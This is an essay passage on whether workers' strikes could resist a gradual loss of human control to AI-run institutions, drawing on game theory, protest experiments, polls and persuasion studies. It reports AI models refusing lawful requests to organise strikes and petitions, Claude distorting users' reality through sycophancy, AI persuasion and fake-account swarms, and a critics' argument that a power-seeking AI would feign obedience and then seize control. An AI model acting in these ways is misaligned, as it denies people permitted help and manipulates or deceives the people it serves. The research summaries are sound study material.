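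Now suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all talk to one another, while Dee talks only to Cal. There are still four pairs who talk. This time Ana, Ben and Cal know that all three are willing, and each knows that the other two know it. With this common knowledge, they walk out. Dee, who can be sure only of Cal, stays at work.

By the same reasoning, Granovetter's failed strike could succeed. After the substitution, one worker has already left and two workers have a threshold of 2. If those two talk and agree to leave together, each will be joining the other and the worker who has already left, which meets the threshold. That makes three strikers, and the rest follow in turn. In Chwe's models, the extreme sensitivity of threshold cascades depends on people watching one another without two-way communication.

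The most helpful contacts depend on how many strikers a stoppage needs. A worker's close friends tend to know one another, so they reach common knowledge quickly, but only in small groups. That may be enough for a loading crew whose absence would close the building. A walkout across a region needs looser ties that reach further, or a public event. A mass meeting in the canteen gives people the same facts as private messages, but it also lets everyone see who else has heard them.

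### When an institution yields

Economists combine these ideas in a model called the regime-change game. An institution's strength, t, is the share of its workers who must strike before it yields. Each striker loses c, a number between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the institution yields. A worker who doesn't strike gets 0 either way, so striking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least c.

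If everyone knows t exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, two outcomes are stable for the same workers, employer and leverage. If all the workers expect a strike, they all strike and win. If they expect none, nobody strikes, because nobody wants to strike alone.

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models the case where nobody knows the institution's strength, t, exactly. Each worker has a private estimate of t, with random error, and strikes if the estimate is below a cut-off x\*. The institution yields if t is at or below a critical value t\*. If the workers share no prior information, two conditions determine t\*.

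- If the institution's strength is exactly t\*, the share of workers on strike must be just enough to make it yield, so that share is t\*.
- A worker whose estimate is exactly x\* must be undecided. That worker puts the chance of success at c, and so the chance of failure at 1 − c.

Both quantities depend on the gap between x\* and t\*. Let σ be the typical size of the errors and Φ the cumulative bell curve. The share of workers whose estimates fall below the cut-off is Φ((x\* − t\*)/σ). The undecided worker's chance of failure, which is the chance that the true strength exceeds t\*, is the same expression, because errors are as likely to be too high as too low. It follows that

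t\* = 1 − c

The critical value does not depend on the size of the error in workers' estimates. Even if workers knew their employer's strength almost perfectly, the employer would yield only if its strength were below 1 − c, because each worker would remain unsure what the others believed. If the workers do share some prior information, the critical value approaches 1 − c as their private estimates become more accurate.

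When striking costs 0.3, an institution yields if its strength is below 0.7. Institutions with strengths between 0.7 and 1 survive, though a full walkout would defeat them. When striking costs 0.6, institutions with strengths between 0.4 and 1 survive.

| Share that must strike (t) | If everyone struck | Private estimates, c = 0.3 | Private estimates, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yields | yields | yields |
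| 0.5 | yields | yields | survives |
| 0.8 | yields | survives | survives |
| 1.1 | survives | survives | survives |

Suppose a strike costs each worker $600 in lost pay and success is worth $1,000, so that c is 0.6. An institution that must yield when half its workers strike is safe at that cost. A fund that pays each striker $300 lowers c to 0.3, which makes vulnerable every institution that must yield when between 40% and 70% of its workers strike, without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Employers can raise c by dismissing strikers, much as the ruler in *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit* (2024) chooses how harshly to punish a failed revolt. In Edmond's model, the regime can manipulate people's estimates of its strength.

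Shared information can bring back the two stable outcomes, in which either everyone strikes or everyone keeps working. If workers trust a public report of how many days' stock the warehouse holds much more than their own impressions, the outcome may depend on what they expect of one another. A strike ballot can help settle those expectations, which may be one reason unions hold ballots even where the law does not require them.

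A failed strike makes the next one harder, because everyone learns that the institution is stronger than t\*. In the simple version above, workers would strike again only if the cost of striking or the institution's strength changed, however accurate their private estimates became. But Angeletos and colleagues show that if workers began with a shared belief that the institution was very strong, new private information can make further strikes possible. Long periods when no strike could happen then alternate with periods when a small piece of news might set one off, so a workforce that lost a strike and has been quiet for years may be closer to another than it appears.

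The game leaves out Olson's free-rider problem almost entirely because it assumes that strikers receive a gain that workers who stay on the job do not. A larger expected turnout can therefore only make striking more attractive. In the warehouse, however, the director would come back for everyone, including workers who had not joined the strike.

### The march in Hong Kong

Cantoni and colleagues tested this assumption on the march that opponents of Beijing's policies held in Hong Kong every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and to guess what share of the other students in the study planned to. They paid a bonus for accurate guesses. About 17% of the students planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students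 reported whether they had gone.

Students who had guessed too low raised their expectations of turnout by about 4.5 percentage points on average, compared with similar students who had not received the figure. Those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. The first group then became less keen to march and the second keener, the opposite of what the regime-change game predicts.

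| Earlier guess | Marched, with the 17% figure | Marched, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Too high | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Only 37 of the students marched, so these percentages rest on few people. The rise among those who had guessed too high is much clearer than the fall among those who had guessed too low, which is only weakly significant. Chance is a less likely explanation because the results from the two separate groups agree, and a check that reassigned the students at random 10,000 times gave similar results to the standard tests.

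Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations, which could all be true. Some students may have treated a big march as a public good that others would provide, as Olson would expect. Students also thought that a larger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a crackdown, and their fear of a crackdown may have outweighed their hope of success. Finally, marching in a small crowd may have been a better way to show commitment. Among the marchers, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends with more extreme political views.

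The result shows that workers can have an upper threshold as well as a lower one, which does not refute Granovetter. Take the original 100 workers, with thresholds from 0 to 99, and suppose each prefers to stay at work once more than 60 others are out. The strike grows as before until 61 people have left. The next worker sees enough strikers already and stays in. An employer that yields to 50 strikers loses, but one that can withstand 79 survives, although all 100 workers were ready to join at some point. An organiser who announced that 70 had already signed up could discourage others from joining.

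Expecting others to turn out may keep fewer people away from a strike than from a march. Colleagues can usually see who crosses a picket line, and a very small strike exposes everyone in it to dismissal. The researchers expect that people will stay away when others join mainly if the movement is long-running and the authorities partly tolerate it. They think a large turnout is more likely to draw others in when a single confrontation will either bring down a dictator or crush the opposition. A slow loss of control to AI-run institutions would probably produce many limited disputes over several years, which looks more like the Hong Kong case. A worker could reasonably decide to leave any one of those disputes to others.

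The experiment also did not test common knowledge in Chwe's sense, because each student received the figure privately in an online survey. If it had been announced publicly, students would also have known that their classmates had heard it.

A later experiment in Hong Kong suggests that taking part in a protest can itself make people more likely to protest again. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Similarly, workers who first walk out over rest breaks, partly for the strike pay, might be more willing to join a later strike over who runs the warehouse, even if they understood the loss of control no better than before.

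## Do people notice a loss of control that happens slowly?

Workers in an AI-run institution might have nothing as definite to object to as the students in Hong Kong, who knew what the march was about. Suppose a haulage firm buys software to plan its routes, and the drivers get home earlier. A year later the software also assigns shifts, which ends some complaints about favouritism. Then it starts to answer customers, set prices and recommend whom to hire, and after six years the managers approve whatever it recommends. The drivers could have welcomed every step, and it would be hard to say which one gave the software control.

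Handing over work can also feel like gaining power. A depot manager who used to spend Sunday evening on the rota can type one sentence and have a better rota in seconds. The manager gets more done while doing less of the work. If wages rise at the same time, the drivers have even less reason to ask who is making the decisions.

People may not notice a loss of control if they don't remember having any. The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Kulveit and colleagues by asking when humans were ever in control. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that no single group was in charge, but that people's preferences and decisions, unequally weighted, have been the main influence on events. That is a reasonable answer for humanity as a whole, but it means less to a driver who never had a say in the routes. If that driver now takes orders from software instead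 of head office, the end of human control could look like a change of boss.

### Getting used to the weather

Researchers can use weather to study how people judge slow change, because temperatures are recorded and people often talk about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and measured how far the temperature was from that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

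People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded when the same weather recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C below the old average prompted extra posts, except where the same week had been that cold for more than five years in a row. The effect faded even faster for unusual heat, although that estimate is less precise.

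To check whether people had stopped commenting because they no longer minded the weather, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention it. Unusual cold and humid heat made those posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People apparently still suffered from the weather after they had stopped commenting on it.

If workers stop talking about a loss of control, that could matter as much as if they stopped noticing it. Drivers who no longer remark on software that overrules them may each go on resenting it and assume that everyone else has accepted it.

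Moore and colleagues also estimated what people treat as normal. It seems to be a weighted average of the weather between two and eight years earlier, with the most weight on the years from two to four. Let T(y) be the temperature in year y, and let the weights w₂ to w₈ add up to one. Then

normal(y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8)

and the weather seems unusual to the extent that T(y) differs from normal(y). Now apply this to anything that grows by a steady amount g each year. Its value k years ago was lower by g × k, so

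perceived change = g × (2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈) = g × average lag

Comparing the present with the recent past leaves out the total change since the beginning. Suppose software takes over another 5% of a firm's decisions every year, and people compare the present with about four years ago. The change seems to be only 20 percentage points after ten years, when software makes half the decisions, and still 20 points after fifteen, when it makes three-quarters of them.

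The researchers applied their version of this average to 40 simulations of the 21st century with high emissions. In the simulations, the country became much hotter, but in 26% of years the temperature was below what people would by then have considered normal.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

The same formula gives a reason for optimism, because the perceived change grows with the speed of the real one. Warming is slow, and random variation from year to year hides much of it. If software took over 20% of a firm's decisions each year, workers would perceive a change of 80 points by the fourth year, which is hard to miss. Staffing also varies less at random than temperature does, so a depot that loses its last human dispatcher in March won't have one again in April by chance. A loss of control over five years should therefore be easier to notice than a century of warming,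 if workers can observe it at all.

That condition may not hold. Anyone can feel the cold, but a driver can't tell from the schedule whether the manager who signed it had any real choice. Climate scientists compensate for people's short memories by keeping records with a fixed starting point. Few firms keep such a record of who makes their decisions.

The Twitter evidence is limited because Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public, and because people may stop tweeting about unusual weather while still knowing that the climate is changing. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and they think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. An AI-run institution could cause similarly sudden shocks, for example if its software dismissed half the workforce overnight.

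Even without a disaster, some ways of recording a slow change make it easier to see. Residents of Princeton, New Jersey, used to skate and play hockey on Lake Carnegie, and they regretted the loss of skating when the lake froze less often, although the town had seen no dramatic climate disaster. Their regret inspired the experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025). Participants saw a chart of a fictional town's winters that showed either the temperature each year or only whether the lake had frozen. The trends in both charts were equally strong.

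Among 799 participants, those who saw the lake chart rated climate change's effect on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw the temperature chart (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The researchers' own account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, adds that the lake group thought the temperature had changed more. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more closely on when it had happened.

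The loss of human control also has yes-or-no signs, such as whether anyone at the depot can cancel a route the software has chosen. Drivers who would not notice the software's share of decisions rising from 60% to 65% might notice the first month in which nobody could cancel a route.

But a more striking display can also mislead. *Know Your Stripes?* tested the popular climate charts that show each year's temperature as a coloured stripe. People who saw one for the first time gave higher and less accurate estimates of past and future warming, and the effect may have been temporary. If a union used such displays, its members' alarm could fade before the ballot. Liu and colleagues measured how serious people thought the change was, but left the effect on action to later research.

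### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans have noticed AI, and more of them dislike it than like it. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five national surveys, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for. Question wording affected how many people answered negatively, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

One of the five comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked much the same question since 2021 about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

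| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were reaching a mass audience. It then barely moved for three years, while AI progressed from drafting emails to managing a café. A moving baseline could explain this pattern, if people first reacted to something new and then compared each year's AI with the previous year's. But the pattern would also appear if everyone inclined to worry was already worried by 2023.

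Another survey suggests that Americans have not simply got used to AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults told Bentley University and Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had been improving for two years before that, and that young adults' views have become more negative by the largest margin.

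Distrust does not stop people from using AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one adult in four uses a chatbot daily, although more adults expect AI to harm them than to benefit them. Users may be aware of the danger and still find each use worthwhile, much as the haulage firm's drivers welcomed each new piece of software.

People can also give a pollster an opinion on a subject they rarely think about. Survey researcher Eileen Yam told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. On some questions about AI, around a fifth of respondents say they are not sure.

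The American results do not describe the rest of the world. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries with many daily AI users (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity alone puts people at ease, though rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

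### Jobs, survival and control

A worker can be very worried about AI without recognising a loss of control. In the Bentley–Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected it to add jobs. A worker who fears only losing their job may stop worrying if the firm guarantees it.

Fear that future AI could threaten human survival is nearly as common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 38% of Americans were very concerned about this and another 35% were somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share who were worried rose from 42% to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A shop steward who campaigned on the risk of human extinction would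 therefore appeal much more to liberal members than to conservative ones.

Control appears to be less divisive. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Some 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the two parties gave similar answers to this question.

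This is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring whether people notice a loss of control, but the question is about what the government should do. Someone who believes humans are firmly in charge can want to keep it that way just as strongly as someone who believes humans are losing control. The eight in ten would be a large audience for a campaign about control, but it is unknown how many of them think humans are already losing it.

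The Quinnipiac poll also found that 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit either answer very well, because nobody in the haulage firm intends any harm and no software agent attacks anyone. People who are watching for a person or an AI that intends harm could miss it.

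Most of the public would accept slower AI progress. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found support for slowing AI but not for stopping it. Both polls concern what AI companies build, but an AI-run institution could steadily gain power using software already on sale.

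All these figures are for adults as a whole, and manual workers may think differently. National polls are too small to show what workers in any one trade think. The United States has roughly three million truck drivers among about 265 million adults, so a sample of 2,140 would contain about 24 of them. The margin of error for a group that size is about 20 percentage points either way.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. He is most concerned about losing work, and imagines self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, and said of AI's future, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it".

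Truck drivers are among Borretti's main examples of people who can halt an economy. Theusch is right that he can't do so alone, but his remark suggests that workers have to recognise their own leverage as well as the loss of control. The Stockholm barista Kajetan Grzelczak thought his job was safe from AI, and Theusch thinks his is in danger. Neither is quoted as seeing his work as a way to influence what AI does. Two men's comments to reporters are weak evidence, but a survey could easily ask workers what they think would happen if everyone in their trade stopped work for a week.

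### Does a warning change what workers intend to do?

*No Rage Against the Machines*, a 2019 paper by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, partly tests whether telling workers about a threat changes their behaviour. It reports three survey experiments with American workers. Zhang told some of them how automation had already affected jobs and how it might do so in future. This convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

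Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh got a more encouraging result in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022). In a representative sample of the US workforce, people who thought they were likely to lose their jobs to robots or AI were more inclined to join a union, retrain or change occupation. This correlation might only mean that anxious people fear automation and also look for protection, so Golin and Rauh also examined whether the fear was a cause. They concluded that a higher perceived risk strengthens both the intention to join a union and support for redistribution.

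The findings on redistribution appear to conflict with Zhang's. This may be because Golin and Rauh concentrated on each worker's own chance of losing a job, whereas Zhang convinced people that American jobs in general were under threat. People can accept that an industry is shrinking and still assume that they personally will be fine. The outcomes also differ, since a frightened worker can see fairly directly what a union is for, while a voter needs some theory of what welfare or trade policy would achieve.

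The union result matters more for physical leverage, because workers who join a union in response to robots add to the associational power that any later strike would need. But these people only told a researcher that they would join. Members pay dues and strikers lose wages, so some of them would free-ride, leaving others to join and strike.

Both papers also dealt with the loss of jobs, not the loss of control. A better test at the haulage firm would be to tell a random half of the drivers that no manager has overruled the software for a year, then compare how many in each half sign up for a union meeting. If the news made no difference, something besides a failure to notice would be keeping the drivers from acting.

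### Are people sleepwalking?

The prediction that people will drift into disempowerment resembles many earlier predictions that people would do nothing about a coming disaster. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named this habit in a 2016 essay, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He argued that forecasters often see that a disaster will happen unless people act, but forget that people probably will. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to prevent a revolution, and later writers made similar mistakes about overpopulation.

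Critics of the gradual account say the public already distrusts AI and will react once its power becomes obvious. Few people took airport security seriously before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, but afterwards the American government built an enormous system of surveillance. Workers may not need a disaster to react, since Hyundai's union objected to humanoid robots before they reached the company's Korean plants. Some critics conclude that an AI system seeking power would do better to seem obedient and then seize it suddenly. If they are right, a slow loss of control is less likely, but a sudden one would give workers no time to organise a strike.

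The polls give the critics considerable support, since 73% of adults in the country surveyed worry about human survival and 64% think AI is moving too fast. The view that people will fail to notice could still be right only in a narrower form, such as that they will not connect their general alarm with the software that plans their own shifts. Neither the polls nor the experiments have tested that.

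Schubert's argument is also weaker for slow changes than for sudden ones. His examples give forecasters reason to expect a reaction, but they do not show how often people react in time, because that would also require counting the disasters that people foresaw and failed to prevent. In the airport example, people reacted after thousands of deaths on a single morning, and the haulage firm might never have a comparable event.

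Even a strong reaction may fail if it comes late. People may not find out that they can no longer take back control of a firm until they try. The drivers might win a strike for human dispatchers in the seventh year, only to discover that everyone who knew how to plan the routes left in the fourth. The software would then have to keep planning the routes while new dispatchers learned the job.

Other writers think people were losing control without noticing long before AI. They argue that Kulveit and colleagues are wrong to start from a society that can understand and correct its problems, because public understanding and institutions were already too weak. They point to the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. They also cite *Testing Theories of American Politics*, in which the political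 scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

Literacy is a poor guide to what workers understand about their workplace. A loader who struggles with a long document may know exactly who sets the shifts and whether that person ever changes them. The peasants who hid grain from tax collectors understood their position well enough without being able to read. But much of the evidence of lost control would probably be in contracts, audit reports and software settings, where low literacy would matter more.

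Gilens and Page studied whether public opinion affects policy, not whether the public understands what is happening. If their finding holds for AI, the eight in ten Americans who want the government to keep AI under human control could fully understand the problem and still not get their way through elections. A strike depends less on politicians' willingness to listen, so physical workers' leverage would be more valuable, provided they knew they had it.

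## Can AI-mediated information keep workers from recognising or sharing what is happening?

The haulage firm's drivers see their routes and shifts in an app. They may soon be able to ask it why the schedule changed, whether a manager approved it and what other drivers think. A firm that controls the app could use the answers to protect itself. It might change what a driver believes about who runs the firm, or leave that belief alone and make the driver think nobody else shares it. It might also prevent the app from helping the driver call a meeting. Researchers have studied all three kinds of influence, though mostly on voters and citizens.

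### Changing a driver's mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with AI models, across 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the treatment group, the model tried to move them towards a set position. In the average condition, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards that position compared with a control group. A shift of that size would lower a driver's agreement that a person should be able to overrule the schedule from 70 to about 61.

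The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so a firm that knows a great deal about each driver would gain little from using that knowledge to persuade them. With extra training, a small free model became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's main models, so neither a firm nor a union would need a leading model to use this method.

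The models lost some accuracy when they were made more persuasive. Fact-checking rated 81% of their claims as accurate overall, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. People don't seem to have been persuaded by the false claims themselves, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. A firm could therefore mislead its drivers with true statements, for example by reporting that managers approve every schedule and leaving out that they never change one.

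*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from four experiments on presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a Canadian federal election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Short conversations with an AI changed people's preferences by more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. A driver who asks the firm's app about a new schedule may not be told that it might try to persuade them.

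### A chatbot against a shop steward

A union would normally send a person to argue the other side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

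The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted the conversation's effect, and people could barely tell when those claims were false.

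The contest was in text and between strangers, which suits a chatbot. A shop steward usually talks to colleagues in person and has known some of them for years. The drivers also know their depot better than most voters know a policy, but this may not help them much, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

The effects faded a great deal. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation would therefore do little to stop a driver from noticing a loss of control that takes six years. But an employer can repeat itself. Suppose a monthly conversation moves a driver nine points, 40% of any effect survives each month, and the effects add up. After many months, the total just after a conversation approaches

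9 + 9 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.4² + … = 9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points

and it falls to 6 points before the next one. The 40% is close to what the 2025 experiments found after one month. The weak assumption is that the effects add up, since people may stop listening to an argument they have heard before.

### Does a changed opinion change what people do?

A firm that wants to prevent a strike cares more about whether drivers walk out than about their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured how AI persuasion affected the actions of 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could leave the survey and sign a real petition with their name and email address. AI persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

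Across 15 conditions in the first study, how much the AI changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many people it got to sign (a correlation of 0.05). Supplying facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already did.

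This difference may favour the union. The firm has to persuade drivers that nothing is wrong, and even if it succeeds, the change in opinion may not keep them at work. The union can concentrate on getting drivers who already object to a meeting. One of the more effective strategies in the second study, implementation intentions, has people plan when and how they will act. An organiser could apply it by having a chatbot ask each sympathetic driver when they finish work on Thursday and who could give them a lift.

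But the experiment tested only attempts to start an action, and an employer would be trying to prevent one. Signing a petition also takes a minute, while a strike can cost a week's pay. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI raised donations to Save the Children by much more than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. An organiser who used AI to persuade workers to attend a meeting would probably have to persuade them again before the ballot.

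### What happens in ordinary conversations

In all these experiments, someone had told the AI which way to push. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what happens without such instructions, using software to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They did not read users' messages themselves. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

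The study measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would distort a person's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe form, potential distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development.

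Users gave a thumbs-up to the conversations flagged as moderate or severe more often than to conversations in general. Flagged conversations also seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues could not establish why.

These rates are weak evidence about whether chatbots hide a loss of control, because an answer can be bland, plausible and wrong without resembling a delusion. A more useful finding is that Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed. It would probably tell a driver who suspected that software ran the firm that the suspicion was reasonable, but it might also agree with a driver who thought everything was fine. This would leave the drivers divided, but it would not hide the change from those who had noticed it.

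The most common subject of these distortions was what other people were thinking. In the study, those people were often partners or relatives, but a driver could also ask a chatbot whether coworkers at the depot would support a walkout. The chatbot might answer confidently without ever having met them, and the driver might act on its answer instead of asking them.

### Making the employer look strong

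A driver's guess about colleagues depends partly on how strong they all think the firm is. In the regime-change game, workers strike if their private estimate of the employer's strength, t, is below a cut-off, x\*. Edmond adds propaganda to this game. The regime, or here the employer, can secretly pay to raise everyone's estimate by some amount, a. With σ again the typical error and Φ the cumulative bell curve,

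share on strike = Φ((x\* − t − a) / σ)

Suppose a warehouse would yield if half its workers went on strike, so t is 0.5, and workers strike if they estimate t to be below 0.52. The warehouse raises every estimate by 0.05, perhaps by having its app overstate how much stock it holds elsewhere.

| Typical error in workers' estimates | On strike without the exaggeration | On strike with it |
|---|---|---|
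| 0.10 | 58% | 38% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 7% |

The exaggeration defeats the strike in both cases, but it affects the better-informed workforce much more. Accurate estimates lie close together, so a small exaggeration can move nearly all of them past the cut-off.

The table assumes that workers suspect nothing and keep the same cut-off. In Edmond's model, they are fully rational and know that the regime has a reason to exaggerate. Edmond showed in a 2007 draft that propaganda can still work on them if their information is precise enough, because it exploits the differences between their beliefs. A worker can discount what the app reports, but can't see how much the employer exaggerated or how much colleagues are discounting. The result holds even if people also have good private information that the regime cannot manipulate, so a loader who counts the pallets every morning is not fully protected.

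More information can therefore help the regime once people already have plenty, while more reliable information can hurt it. Edmond found that a given percentage increase in reliability matters exactly twice as much as the same percentage increase in quantity, so a 10% gain in reliability roughly offsets a 20% gain in quantity. If both grow at the same rate, the regime becomes less likely to survive.

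For the warehouse workers, this would mean that one stock count the employer can't alter is more valuable than several new screens of company figures. AI makes it easy to produce more information but does much less to make that information reliable. The amount of information and its reliability could easily grow at different rates, and the model's optimistic conclusion depends on their growing together.

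### Invented colleagues

An employer could also distort workers' beliefs about one another directly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) warns of groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal and adapt to replies. Repeated text often exposed older networks of fake accounts. Accounts in a swarm could each write differently and together make an opinion look widespread.

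Suppose ten drivers complain about the software on an online forum, and forty fake drivers reply that the new schedules suit them. The ten keep their opinion but now think that most drivers disagree, and anyone who would strike only alongside many others will stay at work. Employers would not need to frighten anybody to cause the silence that Kuran described.

The evidence that such campaigns work is thin. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which people ran the accounts. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some of the limits on such an operation, but they present the harms as possibilities that depend on platform design. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), on risks in Africa, still described the full capabilities of swarms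 as "emerging rather than entrenched".

Invented colleagues would also be less convincing at a depot, where drivers share a canteen and can ask each other who these people are, than among workers who never meet. Making a movement look small can backfire too. In Hong Kong, students who learned that turnout at a march would be lower than they expected became more likely to join it.

Swarms could do more harm by making workers distrust real messages. If drivers know that some accounts are fake, an employer can dismiss a genuine organiser as a bot. Automatic detection could also flag real organisers as bots, because it looks for accounts that act together, as people in a strike campaign do. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real and fake coordination are hard to tell apart. They expect distrust to push people into private groups. Such groups might suit a loading crew of six who already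 trust one another, but would make it harder for workers across a region to see how many others had joined a strike.

### Blocking the call to meet

An institution that wants to prevent collective action can still allow some complaints. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors in China often left even harsh criticism of the government online but were much more likely to remove posts that could spur collective action. Rulers can use criticism to see where officials are failing, but if they leave up a call to gather, citizens learn that others are ready to act. The software-run warehouse has similar reasons to accept a complaint about a leaning rack but block a message giving a time and place to stop work.

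The same distinction appears in AI models. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sent ten models 216 political requests each, all lawful and peaceful. Half asked for help organising other people, through actions such as strikes, petitions and boycotts. The other half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. The researchers also varied whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table gives the share of English-language requests the models refused.

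| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

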